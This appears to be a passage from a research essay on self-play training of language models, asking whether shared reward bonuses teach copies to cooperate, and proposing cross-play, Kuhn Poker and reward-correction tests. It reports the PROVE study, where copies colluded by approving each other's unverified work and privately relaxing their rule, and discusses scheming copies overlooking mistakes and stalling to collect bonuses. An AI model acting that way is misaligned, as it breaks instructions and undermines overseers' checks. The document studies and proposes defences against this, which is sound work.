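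A learner that assigns values to whole policies behaves differently. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners arrive at the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which is what a superrational player would choose. Language-model developers can unintentionally do something similar when they compare finished models. Suppose a team trains twenty versions with $d = 0.1$ and keeps the one with the highest average reward in self-play. A version that plays safe against its copy scores 0.1 and one that attacks scores 0, so the team would keep a safe one, even though each training run pushes toward attack. In a zero-sum game all twenty would score 0, so this selection couldn't favour cooperation.

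The source of the reward can matter too. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer, and distinguishes the agent's decision theory from the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Game code rewards actual results, so this distinction doesn't arise in the draw game. It could arise if a judge scored each move as if both copies had made it. That judge would reward safe play whenever $d$ was positive.

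### When the copies share the whole reward

If the copies' rewards have no competitive part, the copies can learn to cooperate without thinking about copies. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) consider games in which all players receive the same payoff and interchangeable players use the same strategy. They prove that if no small change to the common strategy raises the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing only its own strategy, however large the change.

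The proof shows that a small update to both copies has almost the same effect as two separate changes, each by one copy. Suppose each copy shifts 1% of its play to a new action. Exactly one copy then plays it in 1.98% of games, and both do in 0.01%. So if one copy could gain by switching alone, the small joint change would already have raised the payoff.

By the same arithmetic, gradual training is bad at finding improvements that need both copies to change at once. If two copies that always attack each start playing safe 1% of the time, both play safe in one game out of 10,000, and the bonus of 0.1 raises their average reward by 0.00001. Even a training rule based only on the copies' joint reward would barely push them toward safety at first.

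Emmons and colleagues also show a limit on what identical strategies can achieve. Two self-driving taxis must serve two groups of passengers, and earn 2 if they go to different places and 1 if they go to the same place. If both must use the same strategy, the best they can do is each toss a coin, for an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this by changing only its own strategy. Language models in self-play can do better because the prompt gives each copy its role, so "player 0 goes to work, player 1 goes home" is a single policy that earns 2.

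The theorem still holds approximately if the players' payoffs differ slightly. This approximation doesn't help in the draw game at $d = 0.1$ and $t = 0.4$, where the copies' rewards can differ by 0.8 and either copy gains 0.3 by switching when both play safe.

### What it takes to learn cooperation with similar players

A learner can acquire a disposition toward copies if it gets information about who its opponent is. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022), two players each choose a policy for a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Before acting, each policy observes a single noisy number measuring how different the two policies are. One simple policy cooperates if that number is below some threshold and defects otherwise.

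Cooperation can then be stable for purely selfish players. In one version, cooperating gives the other player 3, defecting gives oneself 1, and noise adds between 0 and 1 to the true difference between the players' policies. If both players use a threshold of 1, they always cooperate. A player who lowers its threshold to 0.9 defects in 20% of games and gains 0.2. But the two policies now differ by 0.1, so the other player defects in 10% of games and the first player loses 0.3.

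Ordinary training still didn't find this arrangement. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection earns −5. The networks took turns adjusting their policies to do as well as possible against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection, with an average score of −5.26. In another 28 runs, each network first practised against exact copies of itself and against random policies. Of these pairs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average score over all 28 was −2.77.

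The networks' cooperation depended on preparation, and they quickly lost some of that cooperation once they trained against each other. In SPIRAL's self-play on poker and Tic-Tac-Toe, the role prompts don't identify the opponent, and the model never plays against strangers, so it has no chance to learn to tell them from a copy.

### Counting the effect on the other copy

The self-play update treats the other copy as fixed, although both copies have the same weights and both will change. What would happen if the update accounted for this?

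For player 0, this adds the effect on $J_0$ of moving seat 1's weights, and for player 1 the effect on $J_1$ of moving seat 0's. When we put in the split into $Z$ and $C$, these two extra terms contain the same shared part as the original update and the same competitive part with its sign reversed. If we give them a weight $w$ from 0 to 1, the update becomes

$$g_w = (1 - w)\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_0}\bar{Z} - \nabla_{\theta_1}\bar{Z}\big) + (1 + w)\,\frac{d}{d\theta}\bar{C}(\theta, \theta).$$

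At $w = 1$ the competitive part vanishes, so training follows only the shared part. In the draw game with $d = 0.1$, any model that sometimes plays safe would then learn to do so more often, as superrational players would. But in a zero-sum game such as poker, the shared part is also zero, so the model would learn nothing about how to win. A developer who wants a strong player therefore has good reason to leave this term out.

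Intermediate values of $w$ give a mixture. In the draw game, mutual safety becomes stable once $w$ reaches $(t - d)/(t + d)$, or 0.6 in the example, where the competitive signal is 60% weaker. The formula has the same form as the reward Liao and colleagues used in Deal or No Deal, where each player received its own points plus $\lambda$ times the other's. In self-play between copies, counting the effect of shared weights amounts to adding a share of the opponent's reward to each copy's own.

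A different approach, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA, 2018), adds a term to a player's update for the effect of its current policy on the opponent's next update. LOLA has produced cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but it would add very little in the draw game. When both players play safe, the pull toward attack is 0.3 for each, and LOLA's extra term is 0.05 times the size of the opponent's learning step. The step would have to be above 6 to outweigh that pull, and the probability of playing safe only ranges from 0 to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues found that LOLA could lead to cooperation in their game, but less reliably than practice against copies.

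### PROVE: copies that approve each other's work

The closest recent evidence that rewards for results can favour collusion between language-model agents comes from a non-competitive game. In *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026), two agents with the same weights work through ten episodes together. In each episode, each agent solves its own task and then accepts or rejects the other's work. An agent is allowed to accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. Logs run to thousands of characters and the agents can exchange only about a thousand, so the rule requires them to reject every time.

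An agent's verdict counts as right if it matches whether the work was in fact correct. Both agents receive 10 points for each right verdict, whoever gave it. Their rewards are always equal, so the competitive part is zero and the shared part is the entire reward. The untrained model solves about 87% of its tasks. Accepting without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3:

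| Verdicts without the log | Average reward of each agent |
|---|---|
| both reject | 2.6 |
| one accepts, one rejects | 10.0 |
| both accept | 17.4 |

Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. With the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, this happened in 65.0% of episodes, but never in the first one. The weights didn't change during the game. An agent rejected the other's work, learned from the feedback that the work had been correct, wrote itself a private note that relaxed the rule, and later accepted without the log. In an earlier set of games with the same model, 98 of 100 agents wrote such a note before their first acceptance without the log.

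Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward. An agent lost 1 point for accepting without the log and got 0 for rejecting without it, whether or not the other agent's work was correct. If the log had arrived, the agent gained 1 point for a right verdict and lost 1 for a wrong one. The agents still saw the old reward during play. After 12 updates on 192 six-episode games in total, collusion on new tasks fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%.

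They also argue that training on the original reward would strengthen the collusion. The calculation above supports this, but they report no training run that tested it. A moderate penalty for approving faulty work would not be enough either. Faulty work is so rare that, if a right verdict earns 1, the extra penalty would have to be above about 11.

This collusion doesn't require a disposition toward copies. An agent that accepts raises the average reward of both by 7.4, whatever the other does, so it has a reason to accept even if it doesn't expect the other to do the same. The tests with mixed pairs fit this explanation. An untrained agent accepted without the log in 72.5% of its verdicts when its partner was also untrained, and in 69.0% when its partner was a trained agent that almost always refused. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used the same game with three other models. It found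 that after the rewards stopped, an agent with a history of collusion still accepted 56% to 99% of a newcomer's unverified work, depending on the model, although the newcomer never did the same.

PROVE therefore shows copies learning a habit that earns both of them reward but breaks their instructions. The shared reward was large and conflicted with those instructions, whereas in self-play on board games it is usually a small addition to a competitive reward.

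### The link to scheming

An AI is scheming when it covertly pursues its own goals during training, for instance by behaving well only to keep its developers from changing it. A scheming AI would be more dangerous if its copies acted together. Developers often train a model on the reward it earns within a single episode, meaning one game or one task. A model that wants only this reward has no ordinary reason to help a copy in another episode, because doing so doesn't increase its own reward.

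Superrational reasoning would give a copy a reason to help copies in other episodes. Suppose each copy can give up 0.1 of its own reward to raise the reward of a copy in another episode by 0.5, perhaps by overlooking a mistake it should have reported. A copy gains nothing from its own gift, but if it expects all the others to choose as it does, it would conclude that it is 0.4 better off when everyone gives than when nobody does. Training on episode reward would discourage such gifts, since each one lowers the giver's reward by 0.1, but only if the model makes them often enough during training for the updates to affect them.

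If a model's goal is a state of the world instead of its own reward, its copies share that goal and can cooperate as teammates do, without any of this reasoning. Whether a model reasons about its copies matters mainly if each copy's goal is its own reward.

Even small shared rewards may matter here, because for exact copies only the sign of the shared gain counts. A draw bonus of 0.001 is far too small to change what a model learns from the policy gradient, but it would be enough for two perfect reasoners to prefer a draw. A model that reasons this way might therefore cooperate with its copy even if the training signal is weak. Experiments with similarity scores show that several models already reason this way, and the tendency may grow. Kundu and colleagues cite evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 in which Anthropic found that more capable models held attitudes more favourable to evidential decision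 theory. Self-play might not correct the tendency, because it could teach a model to attack in one game without changing its general reasoning, much as people learn to bluff at poker without becoming liars elsewhere.

The same formula also gives a reason to doubt that this training teaches a model to cooperate with its copy. With a bonus of 0.001 and an attacker's edge of 0.4, mutual safety requires a similarity of 99.75%. Two copies in a game have different prompts, see different cards and sample their outputs at random, so neither could be that sure of their similarity. Kundu and colleagues themselves say that meeting an exact copy is rare, since it requires the same model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompt. The model would also have to know about the bonus, which usually appears in the training code and not in the prompt. If it has to discover the bonus from experience,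 it depends on updates that are too weak to teach it. Many of the added rewards in published systems, such as those for correct format, are also separable, so they give the copies nothing to coordinate on.

The case against the idea that a small shared reward will teach a model to side with its copies is stronger than the case for it. The models that cooperated at high similarity scores did so with no such reward in the experiment, so removing a draw bonus from self-play probably wouldn't stop them from reasoning that way. The worry is more serious when a model already reasons this way and is given a large, openly stated shared reward, like the one in PROVE.

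## Tests for cooperation between copies, and changes to the reward

A team that trains a model in self-play can test directly for cooperation between the copies. Its game records already contain both copies' rewards and every move, and a few extra training runs and games against other models would provide most of the remaining evidence. In Kuhn Poker, the team can even calculate how many chips each departure from good play loses and how much bonus it earns.

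### What to record during training

The simplest measurement is the sum of the two copies' rewards per game, which is twice the shared part. It is most useful when split by reward term, because the total can rise for reasons other than cooperation. If the program gives a bonus on every turn, the sum of the bonuses is the number of turns times the average bonus per turn. A rise in the average means the copies are making fewer errors or writing shorter answers. If the number of turns rises instead, the copies may be stalling.

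The copies may also just be playing better, so one has to compare games at the same level of skill, and fixed test positions are a good way to do this. In Tic-Tac-Toe, a short program can list every position where the player to move can win at once, and mark those where waiting would still guarantee a win. A weak player overlooks wins whether or not waiting is safe, while a model that had learned to stall for MARSHAL's bonuses would wait mainly where it was safe. The team would still need to compare it with a model trained without the bonus. A model rewarded only for wins and losses has no reason to prefer a quick win to a certain later one, so it might also wait.

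The closest published comparison is the set of Tic-Tac-Toe specialists that Yuan and colleagues trained with different weights on the length term. Their Tic-Tac-Toe scores hardly differed, but the same models also played two games they hadn't trained on. A score of 100 is perfect play:

| Weight on the length term | Connect Four | Leduc Hold'em |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.35 | 28.61 |
| 0.5 | 22.75 | 43.00 |
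| 1.0 | 18.25 | 50.46 |

Connect Four can last 42 moves, so a habit of passing up wins should lower the score more there than in Tic-Tac-Toe. The score fell by about five points from the first row to the last, roughly four times the standard error of the difference. Alone, this drop would suggest stalling. But the score in Leduc Hold'em, a poker game with six cards, rose by 22 points across the same models. Shorter answers may have helped there, or results on unfamiliar games may vary a lot between training runs. Yuan and colleagues report only one model per weight, so we can't tell. A convincing comparison would need several runs at each weight. Playing enough games is easier, because about 1,250 in each condition would usually distinguish a draw rate of 30% from one of 25%.

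### Partners from another training run

Cross-play, in which a model plays partners it didn't train with, comes closer to separating cooperation from skill. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game to show how much cross-play can reveal. Two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, both score 1, except that one lever is worth only 0.9. Two players that train together settle on one of the nine better levers and always score 1. Players trained separately have probably settled on different levers, so they match only about one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would do far better if both chose the lever worth 0.9.

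Hu and colleagues then trained small neural networks to play the full version of Hanabi, where the highest score is 25. They trained 12 networks with each method and had them play in all combinations.

| Training method | With the partner from training | With partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| self-play with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
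| all three | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the first column are almost identical, so they did not reveal the differences in the second. Some networks had developed private codes. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Hu and colleagues propose a method called other-play, which shuffles the names of the colours separately for each player in every training game, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working.

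Partners from other runs of the same method can be too similar to a network to reveal all of its coordination problems. In Hanabi, one self-play network averaged 20.99 with networks that differed from it only in their random starting point, but 9.15 with 20 members of a board game club. The best other-play network averaged 15.75 with the same people. Even in a toy version of Hanabi, 30 separate self-play runs in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) split between two conventions, and players with different conventions failed to coordinate.

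In Hanabi, the entire reward is shared. In a zero-sum game, changing the partner can't change the sum of the rewards. If a bonus adds a shared part, a useful measure is

$$G = \bar{C}(\text{own copy}) - \bar{C}(\text{stranger}),$$

the part of the average shared reward that depends on playing a copy. Format bonuses mostly cancel in this difference as long as the stranger writes valid answers equally often.

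Language models complicate the comparison because two fine-tuned versions of the same base model already have a lot in common. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* found that copies can often match each other's choices even without any game training. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such agents can coordinate from a written description of the game, without any training on it. A team would therefore need to measure $G$ before training as well and look at how it changes.

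### What should change with a stranger

If extra draws or turns depend on the other copy's help, they should be less common against an unfamiliar opponent of equal skill, while the ability to write valid answers should stay the same. But the result also depends on how that opponent was trained. Suppose that models trained with a draw bonus learn to play safe 90% of the time, models trained without it learn to play safe 30% of the time, and a game is drawn only if both players play safe.

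| What the model learned | Against its own copy | Against a separate run with the bonus | Against a separate run without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| writing valid answers | valid | valid | valid |
| delaying a certain win | delays | delays | delays |
| playing safe | 81% draws | 81% draws | 27% draws |
| a private signal for agreeing to draw | many draws | few draws | few draws |

Cross-play with a model from a separate run that also used the bonus can expose a private signal, but not a habit that every such run learns. Detecting that habit requires an opponent trained without the bonus. A player can delay a certain win without its opponent's help, so cross-play can't detect the delay, and the fixed test positions are the better tool. To match the players' skill, the team could choose versions that do equally well against several outside opponents.

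No published study appears to have made this comparison with language models in a competitive game. SPIRAL's self-play figures leave out draws, but Liu and colleagues also had its three single-game specialists play one another, and those win rates allow a rough estimate of how often the specialists drew. If each pair plays equally often and no game is drawn, the three win rates add up to 150%. The total was 143.5% in Tic-Tac-Toe, which implies about 4% draws, and 130.8% in Simple Negotiation, which implies about 13%. Only one of the three specialists had trained on each game, so the low draw rates may reflect unequal skill.

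Liu and colleagues also measured how often the model beat its own version from 16 training steps earlier. It won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games at the three stages they report. A version that recent would share most of the model's habits, so it is a poor substitute for an unfamiliar opponent.

### An exact check in Kuhn Poker

In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), Harold Kuhn worked out every optimal strategy for both players and showed that the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both play optimally. Each player antes one chip, and a bet is one more chip.

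The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. After a check, it bets every king and a third of its jacks. After a bet, it calls with the king, folds the jack and calls with the queen a third of the time. The first player can open with a bluff on the jack with any probability $\alpha$ from 0 to 1/3. For a given $\alpha$, it must open with a bet on the king with probability $3\alpha$, check the queen, and call a later bet with the queen with probability $\alpha + 1/3$.

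Against an equilibrium opponent, $\alpha$ makes no difference to the first player's chips, but it does affect how many turns that player gets. From the strategies above, the first player takes a second turn in

$$\frac{4}{9} - \frac{\alpha}{3}$$

of hands, which is 1/3 of them at the highest $\alpha$ and 4/9 at $\alpha = 0$. A bonus for every turn therefore favours $\alpha = 0$. If several runs with the bonus ended near zero and runs without it ended at various values, the bonus would be the likely cause. One run would not be enough, because in a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the average strategy moved along this family of equilibria without any bonus.

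Changing the bet size would make the effect show up in the chip results too. Kuhn also solved the game for other bet sizes. If the bet is half the ante, the first player's only equilibrium strategy always opens with a bet when holding the king. Always checking would then cost the first player 1/30 of an ante per hand against an equilibrium opponent.

A low $\alpha$ would show that the bonus affects play, but it would not be evidence of cooperation, because the first player can collect the bonus alone. The second player would have to cooperate by betting after a check, which gives the first player the extra turn. The table assumes that the first player uses the equilibrium strategy with $\alpha = 0$.

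| What the second player does after a check | Extra turns for the first player, per hand | Cost to the second player, in chips per hand |
|---|---|---|
| bets every jack instead of a third of them | 2/9 | 0, or up to 2/9 if the first player adapts |
| bets every queen instead of none | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Betting the queen is the clearer sign of cooperation. The second player loses chips by doing this, while the first player gains those chips and, at MARSHAL's largest bonus, another 0.18 in reward. A beginner might bet the queen by mistake, so a team should check whether queen bets are more common with the bonus than without it.

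This test doesn't require many complete games. Kuhn Poker has only 12 decision points, six for each player. Sampling 1,000 answers at each would estimate the probability of each choice to within about three percentage points, and the average result for any pair of players can then be calculated. The calculation removes the luck of the cards, which made MARSHAL's Kuhn Poker results so uncertain.

The same probabilities give a strategy's exploitability, which is how much an opponent could gain by playing the best reply to it. High exploitability is a sign of bad play, but not necessarily of cooperation. In the survey's simulation, a simple learning rule called fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.33 after 2,000 rounds without a bonus. Results against an equilibrium opponent are also incomplete, because such an opponent doesn't punish extra bets with the jack. *AlphaExploitem* (2026)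 tests a poker program, which isn't a language model, against both equilibrium strategies and deliberately flawed ones.

In MARSHAL's published results, the Kuhn Poker specialist lost 0.103 chips per hand as second player against the equilibrium opponent. An equilibrium player would have won 0.056, so the shortfall was 0.16. Ordinary mistakes are the more likely explanation, because the shortfall was 0.20 before training, although betting every queen could account for nearly all of the 0.16. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often the model bets with each card.

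### Changing how the program counts the reward

If tests found cooperation, the most direct correction would be to replace player 0's reward with $Z = (R_0 - R_1)/2$ and player 1's with $-Z$. The shared part of the reward would then be zero in every outcome. Both players would get zero for a draw, whatever its bonus, and if each player earned the same bonus for an extra turn, the two bonuses would cancel.

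However, each copy would now gain from the other's format errors. With a format bonus of 0.1, a copy would gain 0.05 from an opponent's error. The gain would be much larger with MARSHAL's penalties. If an invalid answer earns −10 and gives the opponent 2 for the win, the opponent's corrected reward is 6, three times that of a normal win. In a game with free conversation, a copy could try to cause such errors by writing confusing messages. The correction would also turn the format bonus from a harmless separable term into a coupled one, and halve each copy's reward for its own good formatting. In a cooperative game such as Mini Hanabi, it would remove all reward. A more careful version would correct only coupled terms in competitive games, such as the score for a draw.

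Another correction credits each bonus only to the turn that earned it, as UnstableBaselines does, while still crediting every turn with the later results of the game. With $g_k$ for the game reward on turn $k$ and $f_k$ for the bonus, the credit is

$$A_k = (g_k + g_{k+1} + \dots + g_K) + f_k - b.$$

If later format bonuses don't count towards earlier turns, a move that ends the game earns the same bonus as an equally well-written move that prolongs it, so the bonus no longer gives the model a reason to stall. Little is lost, because a copy earns its bonus as soon as it writes the answer. One exception is that a long early answer can use up context that later answers need, and the later bonuses can't teach the model to leave that room. Yuan and colleagues set their limit of 2,048 tokens per turn by dividing the model's 32,768-token context over about 16 turns.

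The game rewards have to stay in the sum, or a helpful early move gets no credit for the later rewards it leads to. Yuan and colleagues also tested MT-GRPO, which compares each turn's reward with rewards on the same turn in other games. A Tic-Tac-Toe specialist trained with it scored 50.1 in Tic-Tac-Toe instead of 53.7, and 36.7 in Mini Hanabi instead of 50.5. Yuan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to weaker credit for long-term effects. This is some evidence against treating all rewards turn by turn, but nobody seems to have tested a version of MARSHAL that treats only the bonuses that way.

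A team could also end the bonus once the model has learned the format, much as Bansal and colleagues faded out the rewards for standing in their Sumo experiments. This would remove the copies' shared interest in longer games, but format errors may then return, especially in games that punish them lightly. In Codenames, a player who makes an invalid move only loses a turn, whereas in Tic-Tac-Toe the player loses the game, so each copy has a good reason to keep its format correct. The team could monitor the error rate and restore the bonus if it rose.

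### Changing the partner

Training against older versions or other models makes it harder for two copies to develop a joint habit. But the program still gives the learner its bonus, so the learner can get more reward by delaying a guaranteed win against any opponent.

A fixed opponent can also make the model too specialised. Yuan and colleagues trained a Tic-Tac-Toe specialist against the weaker search program instead of its own copy. When it moved first, its average result against that program was 0.76, compared with 0.51 after self-play, but its average against the stronger program was −0.38, compared with −0.28. When they trained a Kuhn Poker specialist against an equilibrium strategy, it lost every one of its Tic-Tac-Toe test games. It had probably stopped writing valid answers for that game, since even a poor player would occasionally draw. The self-play specialist did not have this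 problem.

Training against varied opponents may help, but it doesn't guarantee success with unfamiliar players. Hu and colleagues also trained a population of agents on Hanabi, and their cross-play scores weren't high. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) instead changes the training rule so that players don't rely on conventions to interpret each other's moves. In three-player Hanabi, its simplest version scored 20.5 with its own copies and 20.4 with players from other runs, while other-play scored 24.0 and 17.4. The new rule almost eliminated the gap, but its self-play score was 3.5 points lower. In a competitive game with a small bonus, a similar loss could outweigh the benefit, since the players may not rely on such conventions in the first place.

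### Making the bonus unnecessary

Some bonuses exist only because language models make illegal moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) prevent such moves by having Gemini 2.5 Flash write code that checks whether a move is legal. The model tests the code in a game and revises it after errors. During play, the model proposes a move, and if the code finds it illegal, the model receives a warning and tries again.

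The code prevented every illegal move in 145 one- and two-player TextArena games, including Kuhn Poker, during test runs of 1,000 steps from ten random starting points per game. The search needed 14.5 revisions on average, though chess took 64. In 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%.

In self-play, this kind of checker could replace the bonus for valid moves and the penalty for invalid ones. It would also make game lengths easier to interpret, because longer games could no longer be the result of fewer invalid moves.

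A move checker wouldn't replace MARSHAL's bonus for short answers, which is the larger source of its common interest in longer games. It also wouldn't suit games of free conversation, and Lou and colleagues left out nine of these, including Codenames. If training used only the accepted moves, the model might never learn the rules and would then fail without the checker. Lou and colleagues used their checkers only during play and didn't train the model, so the effect on self-play is unknown.

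Yuan and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so another team could run some of the missing tests without training anything, by sampling the models' moves in the 12 Kuhn Poker situations and in Tic-Tac-Toe positions with an immediate win. Repeated training runs with and without the bonus would take more compute but would be within reach of a university group, since Yuan and colleagues trained their models on a single server with eight graphics processors.
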